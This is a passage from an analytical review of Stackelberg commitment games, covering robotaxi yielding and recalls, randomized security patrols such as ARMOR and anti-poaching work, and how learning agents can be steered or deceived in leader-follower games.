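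The 5% figure does not justify programming a robotaxi never to yield. People drove through first in 10 trials in a simulator, where a crash hurts no one, but a policy that fails once in 20 encounters would be intolerable on a real road. Each person also met each type of car only about four times, which gave them little chance to learn that one type would give way if they went first.

### Punishing drivers who push in

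Most people learn this when they have enough chances. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people recruited online play 20 rounds of a driving game against a self-driving car. The two approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the one that started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. Players could ignore the car's right of way and drive onto the bridge, which the researchers called bullying, and the car would then back off to avoid a collision.

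For 18 players, the car always behaved this way. About 15% of players never bullied it, but all 16 who bullied it once did so again. One said the car was "completely submissive" and that they had acted in their own interest. Only 32% of this group described their driving as fair.

For another 37 players, the car punished bullying in the next round and then returned to normal if the player behaved. The researchers needed a punishment that was safe and did not waste more of the car's time than necessary, and they defined it by adding one condition to the leader's problem:

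> choose a policy *x* to maximise *u*(*x*, BR(*x*)), provided that *v*(*x*, BR(*x*)) is at most *θ*

Here *θ* is the most that the follower may earn in the punishment round. Without this limit, the car's best policy in the bridge game is to cross first every time, whoever has the right of way, so the ordinary Stackelberg leader would itself be a bully. The harshest punishment, blocking the bridge for ever, hurts both sides. Cooper and colleagues set *θ* at 2 cents, and the car then drove onto the bridge and blocked it for 18 seconds before crossing.

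In the simplified game used to calculate the policy, a player earns about 12 cents for crossing first and about 10 for crossing second. Bullying therefore gains a player around 2 cents but costs 8 to 10 cents in the next round. Of the 31 players in this group who bullied the car once, 14 never did it again.

| | Bullied once only | Bullied more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Car always backed off | 0 | 16 |
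| Car punished bullying | 14 | 17 |

A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). Most of the 17 repeat offenders also stopped after a few more rounds. Players did not seem to resent the punishment much, since 85% called the car's driving fair, compared with 91% in the other group.

The punishing car also honked, both while a player was bullying it and throughout the punishment round. Informal observation had suggested that without the horn, players did not understand why the car was behaving strangely. A threat, like a commitment, works only if the other side recognises it. Because the honking accompanied the delay, the experiment can't separate their effects, although players' comments afterwards mostly mentioned the delay.

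Unlike the persuasive planner, this car has a threat it can carry out without endangering anyone. It backs off from the collision and punishes the other driver later. But this depends on meeting the same driver again. On a real road, the driver who cuts in is usually gone by the next junction, and a robotaxi that blocked the next driver instead would be punishing a stranger. A company could share its cars' memory of number plates across the fleet, but blocking a road for 18 seconds would also delay the car's own passengers and everyone queuing behind. Cooper and colleagues leave open how such a policy would work alongside the safety rules of a real self-driving car.

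### Following a police officer

Public evidence about how assertively robotaxis now drive comes mostly from incidents, so it provides little information about ordinary trips. Broaddus and colleagues cite a 2023 video analysis by Brown and colleagues, which found that self-driving cars sometimes failed to yield when they should have and sometimes failed to go when someone had yielded to them.

Recent safety recalls concern cars that moved when they should have waited. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went out. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had fixed this. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)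 reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

Waymo filed two more recalls that month. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One addresses cars entering closed motorway lanes, which happened 11 times between 1 October and 9 November without any collisions. Waymo has no permanent remedy yet and has taken its cars off motorways.

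The other recall concerns police hand signals. Cars stopped when an officer told them to but did not always stay stopped. Claims Journal quotes Waymo's account of a collision in which the car followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

An officer directing traffic is clearly a leader, and her signal to stop holds until she gives another one. Waymo's account suggests that the car treated the signal as applying only while it could see her. Much of the theory in earlier sections concerns whether the follower can observe the leader's move at all. This case shows that a follower may also have to remember the move after losing sight of the leader.

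A car can also fail to recognise that someone is leading. California police sometimes slow a whole motorway by weaving across the lanes with their lights on, and drivers fall in behind. A Waymo caught in one of these rolling roadblocks tried to get past, briefly using the hard shoulder, until the police blocked it. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that no specific traffic rule covers this situation, and that human drivers work out from context that they should let the police car lead.

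These failures are rare relative to the amount of driving. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. Making the cars more obedient also has a risk, because a car that followed every confident hand signal would be easy for anyone to misdirect. Hogan asks what should happen if the person waving a robotaxi through a red light isn't a police officer. To follow safely, a car also has to check whether the person signaling is entitled to lead.

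## Security patrols: committing in front of an attacker

Drivers may disagree about who goes first, but they all want to avoid a crash. A security patrol faces an attacker who wants it to fail and may study it for weeks before acting. Theorists model this as a security game. A defender has fewer guards than targets and commits to a mixed strategy, which gives each target some probability of having a guard. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a particular day, and strikes where he expects to gain most.

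The usual reason for treating the defender as the leader, Conitzer explains, is that she has to choose every day while the attacker doesn't. He can watch her choices until he learns the probabilities behind them, so she never has to announce her strategy.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets. An attacker gains 4 from the first and 2 from the second, but nothing from a guarded target. If the guard is at the first target with probability *p*, the attacker expects 4(1 − *p*) there and 2*p* at the second. Both equal 4/3 when *p* = ⅔. At any other probability, he can expect more than 4/3 from one of the targets.

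| Where the guard is | Expected gain at first target | Expected gain at second target | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always at the second | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| At either with equal probability | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| At the first two thirds of the time, at random | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

A predictable guard concedes at least 2. A fixed rotation is worse, even with the right proportions. If the guard spends two days at the first target and the third day at the second, the attacker waits until the third day, attacks the first target and gains 4. Choosing by an even coin toss does no better than always guarding the first target, so the probabilities have to reflect what the targets are worth.

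If the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, committing neither helps nor hurts her, as in any zero-sum game. But the two sides often value targets differently, and then her commitment can also steer him towards the target she minds losing less. Suppose she loses 3 if an attack on the first target succeeds and 6 if one on the second does, while the attacker's gains stay the same. If she guards the first target 66% of the time, he expects to gain 1.36 there and 1.32 at the second, so he attacks the first. Her expected loss is about 1, compared with about 4 if he attacked the second.

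### What the airport evaluations measured

Police at Los Angeles airport have used a scheduling program called ARMOR since August 2007. It solves a security game with several types of attacker, then draws random schedules for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog teams in its eight terminals. According to *Stackelberg Security Games*, a 2018 survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, a similar program called IRIS has scheduled US federal air marshals since 2009, and the US Coast Guard uses one called PROTECT for port patrols.

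*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes the airport's earlier practice. Police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and rotated through the sites in a fixed order. An attacker who noted the order would have known which road to avoid.

Most of the evidence that ARMOR improved on this comes from the same model that produced its schedule. In that model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored higher than six teams placed uniformly at random, which is a large saving if the model describes attackers correctly. When the researchers made successful attacks hurt the defender four times as much, the schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This was a fairly easy test, because the best coverage in such games depends mainly on the attacker's payoffs. In the two-target example,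 the right figure was still two thirds after the defender's losses changed.

Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory experiments in which people played the attacker for money, in a game about stealing treasure from pirates. ARMOR's method did better than uniform random guarding whether participants could see the guarding strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. This is better evidence because the participants were free to depart from the model's assumptions, though they were not real attackers.

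The public record from the airport is much less informative. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven checkpoint stops. The study gives no comparable figure for the period before ARMOR, and a bigger budget had also allowed the police to run more than one checkpoint at a time. Measuring deterrence directly would require counting attacks that nobody attempted. Police officials and outside experts praised the system. Officers could override its schedules but did not.

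ARMOR's designers did not mind that television stations and *Newsweek* covered it. They designed the schedule for an attacker who knows the probabilities, so publicity does not weaken it and may deter people who would not otherwise have watched the patrols.

### Rangers and poachers

Poaching is common enough to provide data, while attacks on airports are too rare. In *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020), Xu, Perrault and colleagues used ranger records from 2010 to 2016 from two Ugandan national parks, Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls. They divided the parks into one-kilometre squares and estimated how earlier patrols in a square affected the chance of finding poaching there later. They had to adjust for current patrols, because rangers who walk further find more snares.

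More past patrolling was associated with less poaching in every setting tested. Based on the study's coefficients, an increase of one standard deviation in past patrolling lowered the odds of finding poaching by 4% to 26%, depending on the time intervals. The study gives no margins of error for these estimates. Each of the three results for Murchison Falls also matches a result for Queen Elizabeth almost to the third decimal place, and two of these matches are between different time intervals. Two separate parks are very unlikely to produce such matches, so the results for the second park may not independently confirm those for the first.

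The records also suggest that poachers see little of patrols. Of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth, 2,063 were of poaching and only 111 were of poachers. Xu and colleagues reasoned that poachers mostly learn about patrols when their snares disappear. If so, finding snares should deter poachers more than walking does, and it did in six of eight settings.

However, the comparison is weakened because the model estimates a normal level of poaching for each square from the same few years of data. A year with many snares raises that level, which can make the next year look low even if nobody was deterred.

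Deterrence in one place may also move poachers elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found that poaching in a square was more likely after rangers had found poaching in the squares around it. They interpret this as displacement, but it could also mean that poaching clusters. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021), provides more direct evidence, reporting that more patrolling in neighbouring squares of Queen Elizabeth raised the likelihood of poaching in the next period. A defender who judges a patrol only by its effect on the patrolled square will therefore overrate it.

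Counting snares has a similar problem, since a patrol that deterred all poachers would find none. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) combines predictions of poaching with a security game and reports that risk-averse patrol plans increase snare detection by 30% on average. Removing snares saves animals, but the figure does not measure deterrence.

For the most recent review, *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues (2026) screened 57 studies and could use only 15. Areas with patrols tended to have more wildlife, but most also had other protection measures, and the reviewers could not confirm that patrols were the cause. Only three of the 15 studies compared poaching itself with and without patrols. Researchers cannot yet establish how much patrols of any kind help, so they are some way from establishing how much better a game-theoretic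 schedule is than an ordinary one.

### If the attacker may not be watching

A poacher who rarely sees a ranger can't easily learn the patrol probabilities, which a leader-follower model assumes the attacker knows. Undercover officers are even harder to observe, and some attackers won't try. The defender then has to decide whether to plan as a leader or as a player in a simultaneous game, which in general require different strategies.

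Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) showed in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that in many security games the defender does not have to choose between an optimal commitment and a Nash equilibrium strategy. Every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if the attacker strikes only one target and a guard who can cover a set of targets together (a schedule) can instead cover any subset of it.

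The proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. Second, it shows that her best commitment also minimises this payoff. If a commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum, she could guard each of his favourite targets a little more heavily while keeping them his favourites. She would then lose less whichever one he struck, so the original commitment was not her best. The condition on schedules matters because this adjustment may require her to reduce coverage of one target without changing coverage of the others.

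In the two-target example, the defender should guard the first target two thirds of the time whether or not the attacker is watching, but she would prefer him to watch. If he watches, she can steer him to the first target and lose about 1. If he doesn't, then in equilibrium he strikes the second target a third of the time, and she loses 2 on average.

The condition holds at Los Angeles airport, where each checkpoint or dog team covers one target at a time, but not for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg. But Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the marshal would then have to commit to not intervening if that flight were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe it.

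They give an example in which one guard can cover either targets A and B or targets C and D. The attacker has no interest in C or D, and the defender would much rather he attack A than B. Her best commitment is to spend half her time guarding C and D, because more coverage of A and B would make A less attractive to him than B. If the attacker isn't watching, the time spent on C and D is wasted, and her only Nash strategy is to guard A and B all the time.

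Cases where the best commitment is not a Nash strategy seem to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. When there was one attack and each schedule covered two or three targets, such cases made up fewer than 6% of games, and their share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew.

### Attackers who can strike twice

The result fails much more often when the attacker can hit several targets at once. An example from the same study has one guard, one sensitive site, two ordinary sites, and an attacker who strikes two of the three sites.

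| | Defender's loss if guarded | Defender's loss if unguarded | Attacker's gain if guarded | Attacker's gain if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive site | 10 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Each ordinary site | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on the sensitive site is a disaster even if the site is guarded, so a guard's only real use there is to deter the attacker. If the attacker is watching, the defender should guard that site slightly more than two thirds of the time. The attacker then strikes the two ordinary sites, and the defender loses about 5. If the attacker isn't watching, the guard cannot deter him. In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender leaves the sensitive site unguarded, the attacker strikes it and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5.

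With these payoffs, committing is worthwhile if the chance that he is watching is above about 4%, assuming that an attacker who isn't watching behaves as he would in the Nash equilibrium. If he isn't watching, committing raises her loss by a third of a unit, from 12.5 to about 12.8. If he is watching, it lowers her loss by 7.5. Other payoffs would give a different threshold, but when deterrence matters this much, even a small chance that he is watching can justify committing.

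Korzhyk and colleagues propose a more complete model, in which the attacker observes the defender's probabilities with some known chance and otherwise has to guess them. The defender commits without knowing whether the attacker will observe them. The model reduces to the Stackelberg game when the chance is 1 and to the simultaneous game when it is 0. A strategy that is best in both games remains an equilibrium strategy at every value in between, so a defender who meets the condition on schedules and faces a single attack does not need to estimate the chance. In other games, the right strategy may be neither the Stackelberg nor the Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues offer the model as a starting point for research and do not provide a fast way to solve it.

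This kind of uncertainty differs from the kind in Bagwell's argument, where the follower always gets a signal but the signal may be wrong.

### Committing to the part that shows

An attacker may also see some security measures and not others. He can count the uniformed guards at the gate for a month without learning which of two back rooms the plain-clothes officer is in. Conitzer's model of partial commitment groups actions that look the same from outside. The defender can build a reputation for how often she chooses an action from each group, but not for which action she chooses within it. The attacker will expect her to make that choice according to what suits her best at the time.

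His example has four actions for the leader and two for the follower, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| ***b*** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| ***c*** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| ***d*** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays *a*, the follower replies with Right, and she gets a payoff of 2. With full commitment, she plays *a* and *b* equally often, he plays Left, and she gets 6.5. Now suppose he can't tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. He has no reason to believe a promise to play *b*, since *a* looks the same to him and always gives her more. But she can still build a reputation for playing *c* or *d* half the time. In the best outcome available to her, she plays *a* and *d* equally often, he plays Left and Right equally often, and she gets 3.5.

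In randomly generated games, splitting the leader's actions into just two distinguishable groups gave the leader most of the value of full commitment. The simulations used a version of the model in which a trusted mediator also sends each side private recommendations, because the plain version is computationally hard. Conitzer also constructed games where the leader gains almost nothing until every action is distinguishable, and others where the first distinction provides nearly all the benefit. A defender who can make only some of her measures visible should therefore check which ones affect the attacker's choice.

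### Attackers who choose badly, and ties

Everything so far assumes that the attacker picks his best target. Sinha and colleagues call this unrealistic for crimes such as poaching, and describe models in which he only tends towards better targets. One common form is:

> probability of striking a target is proportional to exp(*w* × its coverage + *a*)

Here *a* is the target's attractiveness and *w* is a negative number, so heavier guarding makes an attack less likely but never rules it out. Analysts estimate both from past attacks, so an attacker who knows this has a reason to mislead them. In the pirate experiments, schedules based on models of people's typical mistakes did even better than ARMOR's against some participants.

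How much the attacker's mistakes matter to the defender depends on whether their interests are directly opposed. In the zero-sum version of the two-target example, she loses 4/3 on average whatever he does. In the version where she minds the second target more, if she guards the first 66% of the time, she loses about 1 when he chooses correctly and about 2.5 when he picks each target half the time. He has little reason to be careful, since striking the wrong target lowers his payoff by only 0.04. As in the first section's small game, giving up a little helps her. If she guards the first target 60% of the time, she loses 1.2 to a careful attacker, but a mistake lowers his payoff by ten times as much.

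Bulinski and colleagues found this instability in mixed commitments generally. They especially warn users of security games, because the main purpose of these systems is to randomise, but they note that zero-sum games are exempt. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover most security games. It assumes that the leader's payoff can vary independently in every cell, whereas an attack on an unguarded target gives the defender the same payoff wherever her guards are. But near-ties still arise in security games because, as Guo and colleagues explain, good algorithms avoid giving any target more protection than it needs, which usually leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker.

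Restrictions on schedules can stop a defender from breaking such a tie with a small change in coverage, as in the four-target example in the first section. Simulations by Guo and colleagues suggest that the problem is not rare. In ten settings with three or five guards and 400 to 800 targets, the standard solution overstated the defender's security in 18% to 38% of random games. In 4% to 14% of games, a different patrol strategy would have guaranteed her a better result. They propose identifying the targets that she can never make the attacker's clear favourite and no longer assuming that he will choose them, which adds almost no computing time.

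The problem disappears under the same condition that Korzhyk and colleagues use, provided the defender can remove some coverage from the target she wants the attacker to strike. Airport checkpoints meet the condition, and Taylor and colleagues found that ARMOR's scores for dog patrols hardly changed when they assumed that the attacker broke ties at random or against the police. Air marshals don't meet it, so their schedule may depend both on the attacker watching and on him breaking ties in the defender's favour.

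### Why a partner is not an attacker

A defender can commit without knowing whether anyone is watching because, in security games, guarding a target always helps her and hurts the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues use the small game from the first section to show that this kind of commitment can backfire in other games. If the row player commits to its 50/50 mix but the column player isn't watching, he chooses Left, and the row player averages 0.5 instead of 1. A machine could lose out in the same way if the person working with it hasn't noticed its commitment.

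Randomness protects a guard because the attacker can't prepare for a particular day, but it hurts partners who need to coordinate. If a driver at the narrow gap between parked cars secretly went first on a random two thirds of occasions, the other driver couldn't plan, and both would be worse off.

Evaluations of patrols also treat a lower payoff for the attacker as harmless or good. ARMOR's scores measure only how well the police do. In a shared task, a commitment that helped the leader by harming the follower could score as well on such a measure as one that did no harm, so evidence from patrols cannot show whether the follower would accept it.

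## How learning agents are exploited in either role

Security models usually assume that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs and that the attacker knows the patrol probabilities. In practice, at least one side often has to learn this information, and the other can exploit how it learns.

### Leading a learner

The no-regret learners introduced earlier keep their average regret close to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Regret is the shortfall from what the best single action in hindsight would have earned. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the standard methods. One of them, Hedge, gives each action a weight that grows by a fixed percentage for every unit of payoff the action would have earned, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights.

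Suppose a learner of this kind is the column player in Conitzer's game, facing a strategist who knows how it learns. The strategist plays Up with 49% probability in every round, so Left earns the learner 0.49 on average and Right earns 0.51. If weights grow by 10% per unit of payoff, the weight on Right grows by about 10% relative to the weight on Left every 50 rounds, and after about 2,400 rounds the learner picks Right 99% of the time. The strategist then averages about 2.49 per round and the learner about 0.51, compared with 1 each in simultaneous play.

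As with the patrols, the strategist didn't have to announce anything, and the same thing happens with any no-regret learner. If the wrong reply costs the learner *δ* per round, then:

> share of rounds with the wrong reply ≤ average regret / *δ*

Average regret goes to zero, so the share does too, and the strategist ends up with about its Stackelberg payoff.

This can take a long time. For two actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound on average regret after *T* rounds is 2√(ln 2/*T*). With *δ* = 0.02, as here, the bound allows up to 83% wrong replies after 10,000 rounds and 8% after a million. If the strategist settles for 2.4, the safer choice from the first section, *δ* rises to 0.2 and the bound falls to 8% after 10,000 rounds.

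The learner's regret guarantee holds throughout, because no single action earns more than 0.51 against that mix. Regret takes the opponent's moves as given, so it doesn't account for the opponent choosing them to steer the learner. In the adaptation experiments, people watching a cost bar ended up near a machine's optimum in much the same way.

### Getting more than the leader's payoff

A strategist can sometimes do better still by changing its play over time. Hartline traces this result to Braverman and colleagues (2018) and Deng and colleagues (2019). It affects "mean-based" learners such as Hedge, which rarely choose an action whose running total is far behind another's. The following game shows how it works, with the strategist's payoff first:

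| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist wants the learner to play Right while it plays Down. But the learner will play Right only if the strategist plays Up at least half the time, and the losses from Up then cancel or outweigh the gains from Down. No fixed mix therefore earns the strategist more than 0, which is its Stackelberg payoff.

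Now suppose the strategist plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. This is what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that chooses by these totals plays Left for the first 550 rounds and Right for the last 450. Middle is the best reply to Down, but its total starts so far behind that it catches up only at the end. The strategist earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over all 1,000. Hedge would switch less abruptly, so the exact figures would differ.

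The learner earns nothing overall, but it has no regret because playing its best single action in every round would also have earned nothing. Its mistake shows up in a stricter measure called swap regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action with another in the rounds where it used that action. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned 450.

A no-swap-regret learner would have gained almost nothing on average by replacing any one of its actions with another, and a strategist can't earn much more than its Stackelberg payoff against such a learner. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the strategist's average mix must be one to which Right is a best response, because otherwise the learner would gain by swapping. A leader who had committed to that mix could have earned just as much, so the strategist's average in those rounds is at most the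 Stackelberg payoff. The same is true of every other action. Conversely, according to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), any no-regret algorithm that is safe from this manipulation must have no swap regret. Designers can build such a learner from any ordinary no-regret algorithm with a construction by Blum and Mansour, which Hartline describes.

Ordinary no-regret learners with only two actions already have this protection, because replacing Left with Right wherever Left occurred is the same as always playing Right. So the strategist in Conitzer's game can't get more than 2.5.

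### What the stronger guarantee leaves open

A no-swap-regret learner facing Up 49% of the time still ends up playing Right and averages 0.51, because Right is its best reply. If it could lead by committing to play Right only while the strategist always played Down, the strategist would play Down and the learner would get 1. But an agent that minimises regret abandons such a response rule as soon as Right yields slightly more than Left.

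The cap on the strategist's payoff can also fail if the learner has private information. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) notes that the cap then requires a stricter condition than no swap regret.

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an opponent may also be able to manipulate a group of learners even if every member has no swap regret. The learners could be sellers whose pricing software all faces the same marketplace owner. The sellers choose independently in each round, but their choices can become correlated over time, for instance if two of them switch between the same actions on odd and even rounds. An opponent that varies its play may be able to create patterns that no fixed mix of actions would.

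Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that prevent this if all the learners use them. In every round, the learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves. The researchers also proved that no fast method can prevent it in general unless finding Nash equilibria is much easier than complexity theorists believe.

A more practical obstacle is that every seller must know the other sellers' payoffs. Collina and colleagues rule out shared random numbers partly because regulators restrict what competitors may tell each other, and sellers seem even less likely to share profit figures than random numbers.

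Finding the best way to steer a learner can be hard too. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a small fixed amount per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner, even if the algorithm knows the learner's exact rule. In the games used for the proof, the strategist must set up options before profiting from them, and some options are incompatible. Planning well therefore means finding a large set of compatible items in a network, a known hard problem.

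This result offers a learner limited protection because it concerns the hardest games. In the three-action game above, a single switch halfway through was enough to exploit the learner.

In zero-sum games, a strategist gains little by planning ahead against a learner. Best responding to the learner's current mix already earns at least the value of the game, which is the payoff each side can guarantee itself. The learner's regret bound limits how much more any plan can earn.

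### When the leader has to learn

A strategist who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover them, and the learner can interfere. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that sets itself a regret budget and uses it to act against an opponent who is still exploring.

In Conitzer's game, a row player who doesn't know the column player's payoffs could raise the probability of Up in small steps until he switches to Left. If he is honest, he switches at 50%, but he could behave as if the Up–Left outcome were worth 9 to him instead of 1 and switch at 10%. The row player would then settle just below 10%. Her average would be about 2.1 instead of 2.5, and his about 0.9 instead of 0.5. By lying, he would recover most of what her mixed commitment would have taken from him, and she would still earn more than the 1 she would get in simultaneous play.

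In security games, where the defender leads, a lying attacker does the leader more harm. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, but the attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B. The defender learns by trying different levels of coverage and watching which target the attacker chooses.

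| | Guard at A | Guard at B | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker is honest | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attacker acts as if A were worth 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In both cases the attacker attacks A, breaking a tie in the defender's favour. When he lies, he appears indifferent between A and B at 50% coverage, although A is worth three times as much to him as B.

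The attacker gives up some payoff by lying while the defender is learning. If she tries 60% coverage at A, he has to attack B to keep up the lie, for an expected gain of 0.6 instead of the 1.2 he would get at A. Gan and colleagues leave this loss out because they expect the learning phase to be short compared with the time the defender spends using what she has learned.

They also proved that the attacker can always do best with a lie that leads the defender to play her maximin strategy, which minimizes her loss against the worst possible attacker. She could have worked out that strategy without knowing anything about him, so learning gained her nothing.

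Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extended the analysis to all Stackelberg games. A follower who can fake his replies can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin payoff. He responds as planned to the commitment he wants her to make, and to every other commitment with whatever is worst for her. Replies that fit no consistent preferences might reveal the deception, but he can fake a consistent set of payoffs instead. Birmpas and colleagues showed that he can compute the best such set efficiently.

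One example resembles bluffing about an outside offer. The follower has a safe option that is worth 0.1 to him and nothing to the leader. His other option pays her 1 if she plays her first action and pays him 1 if she plays her second. She plays the first action 90% of the time, the most she can without driving him to the safe option, so she gets 0.9 and he gets 0.1. If he convinces her that the safe option is worth 0.9 to him, he gets 0.9 and she gets 0.1. Lying multiplies his payoff by nine here, and would multiply it by more if the safe option were really worth less.

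### Defences against a lying follower

These lies work because the leader plays whatever strategy she has found to be optimal. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy specifying what she will play against each type of attacker she might identify. The attacker then chooses which type to imitate, knowing how she will respond to each.

Suppose the defender covers A 50% of the time and B only 49% against an attacker who seems to value both targets equally. To keep up that pretense, the liar now has to attack B. He gains 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

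Gan and colleagues first illustrate the policy by having the defender take one percentage point off B's coverage whatever she learns. This removes the attacker's reason to lie, but it also moves the honest attacker from A to B, where the guard is present only 24% of the time. Under the example's payoffs, the defender's loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.76, which is worse than being deceived. She should therefore make the change only for the type that the attacker wants to imitate.

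For security games with a finite list of possible attackers, Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the best policy by their measure. This policy also makes honesty the attacker's best choice. When the list is unknown, they suggest steering the attacker towards one of the tied targets at random, with higher odds for targets where an attack would hurt the defender less.

These defences assume that the liar keeps acting like the type it pretends to be. An attacker planning a single large strike could pretend to be indifferent for months and then attack A for an expected gain of 1.5, whatever the policy specifies for B.

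Good policies are harder to find outside security games. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proved that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes tractable if the policy can randomise and must make honesty the follower's best choice.

They also point out that the follower's deception can help the leader, as in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. If both sides cooperate, each loses 1, and if both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. The follower would defect whatever the leader did, so the leader defects too. But if the follower pretends it would gain 1 from mutual cooperation, the leader can safely cooperate, and each loses only 1.

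This works only if the leader can't randomise, but the model allows her to. Given his pretended payoffs, she needs to cooperate only half the time to keep him cooperating, which reduces her loss to 0.5 and raises his back to 2. He would do better to exaggerate less. If he pretends to gain just 0.01 from mutual cooperation, she has to cooperate about 99% of the time.

### Honest followers can be hard to learn from

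Even if nobody lies, a leader may struggle to learn the right commitment. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who meets a follower of a randomly drawn type in each round, as rangers might meet different kinds of poacher. Earlier work assumed that the leader knew the payoffs of every possible type, but here she knows neither the payoffs nor how common each type is.

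A leader who sees only what each follower does can suffer enormous losses. Games can be constructed in which only a tiny range of commitments earns her anything and all the others look the same, so she can only search piece by piece. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, her total regret in the worst case is on the order of 2<sup>64</sup>. Real followers may rarely have such payoffs, but a leader who knows nothing about their payoffs can't rule this out.

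If the leader also learns each follower's type afterwards, her total regret can grow only as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so her average regret per round goes to zero. At each stage, the algorithm estimates how common each type is, sets aside the rare ones and maps which commitments produce which replies from the rest. It then discards commitments that are clearly worse and repeats the process with half the tolerance for error. In the patrol example, finding out who set a snare could therefore be much more useful than counting snares.

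A skilled follower can also hide the leader's mistakes. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, call this the "curse of expertise". In their model, the leader and follower share the same reward, but only the follower knows how it works. For example, a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively may never crash because human drivers keep moving out of its way, so its results make aggressive driving look as good as careful driving.

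In the hardest case, an expert follower can always secure a decent outcome, and a novice leader sees an improvement only if its action is already close to the right one. The number of rounds needed to get within 0.1 of the best average reward can grow 100,000-fold for every ten dimensions added to the problem. Learning would be far quicker if the follower let the leader control both parts of the task.

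The expert's replies can also speed up learning. If a robot drops goods in the wrong place and a person carries them the rest of the way, the robot can see where they belong and copy the person next time. The benefit depends on whether the correction reveals the right action or only prevents the damage. A driver's swerve is evidence that something was wrong, but a car that learns only from whether it crashed will miss it.

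### When both sides are learning

Many of these results pair a learner that plans ahead with a follower that responds to each round as it comes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead assume that both parties plan ahead. Each party chooses a learning algorithm for the whole interaction, and the researchers look for pairs of algorithms in which neither party would gain by switching.

If one party knows the game perfectly, there is always an equilibrium in which she gets the leader's payoff. She plays her best commitment in every round, and the other party uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, which learns to best respond. This is an equilibrium because she can't get more from such a learner and he can't do better against a fixed commitment. There may be other equilibria in which she gets less.

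The less informed party may be unable to get the leader's payoff in any equilibrium, even if his information is almost perfect. The proof uses two possible games in which his payoffs are identical, so he can't tell them apart from what he earns. If he led, he would want a different outcome in each game. But his opponent prefers the first game's outcome in both, so she would always act as if they were playing the first.

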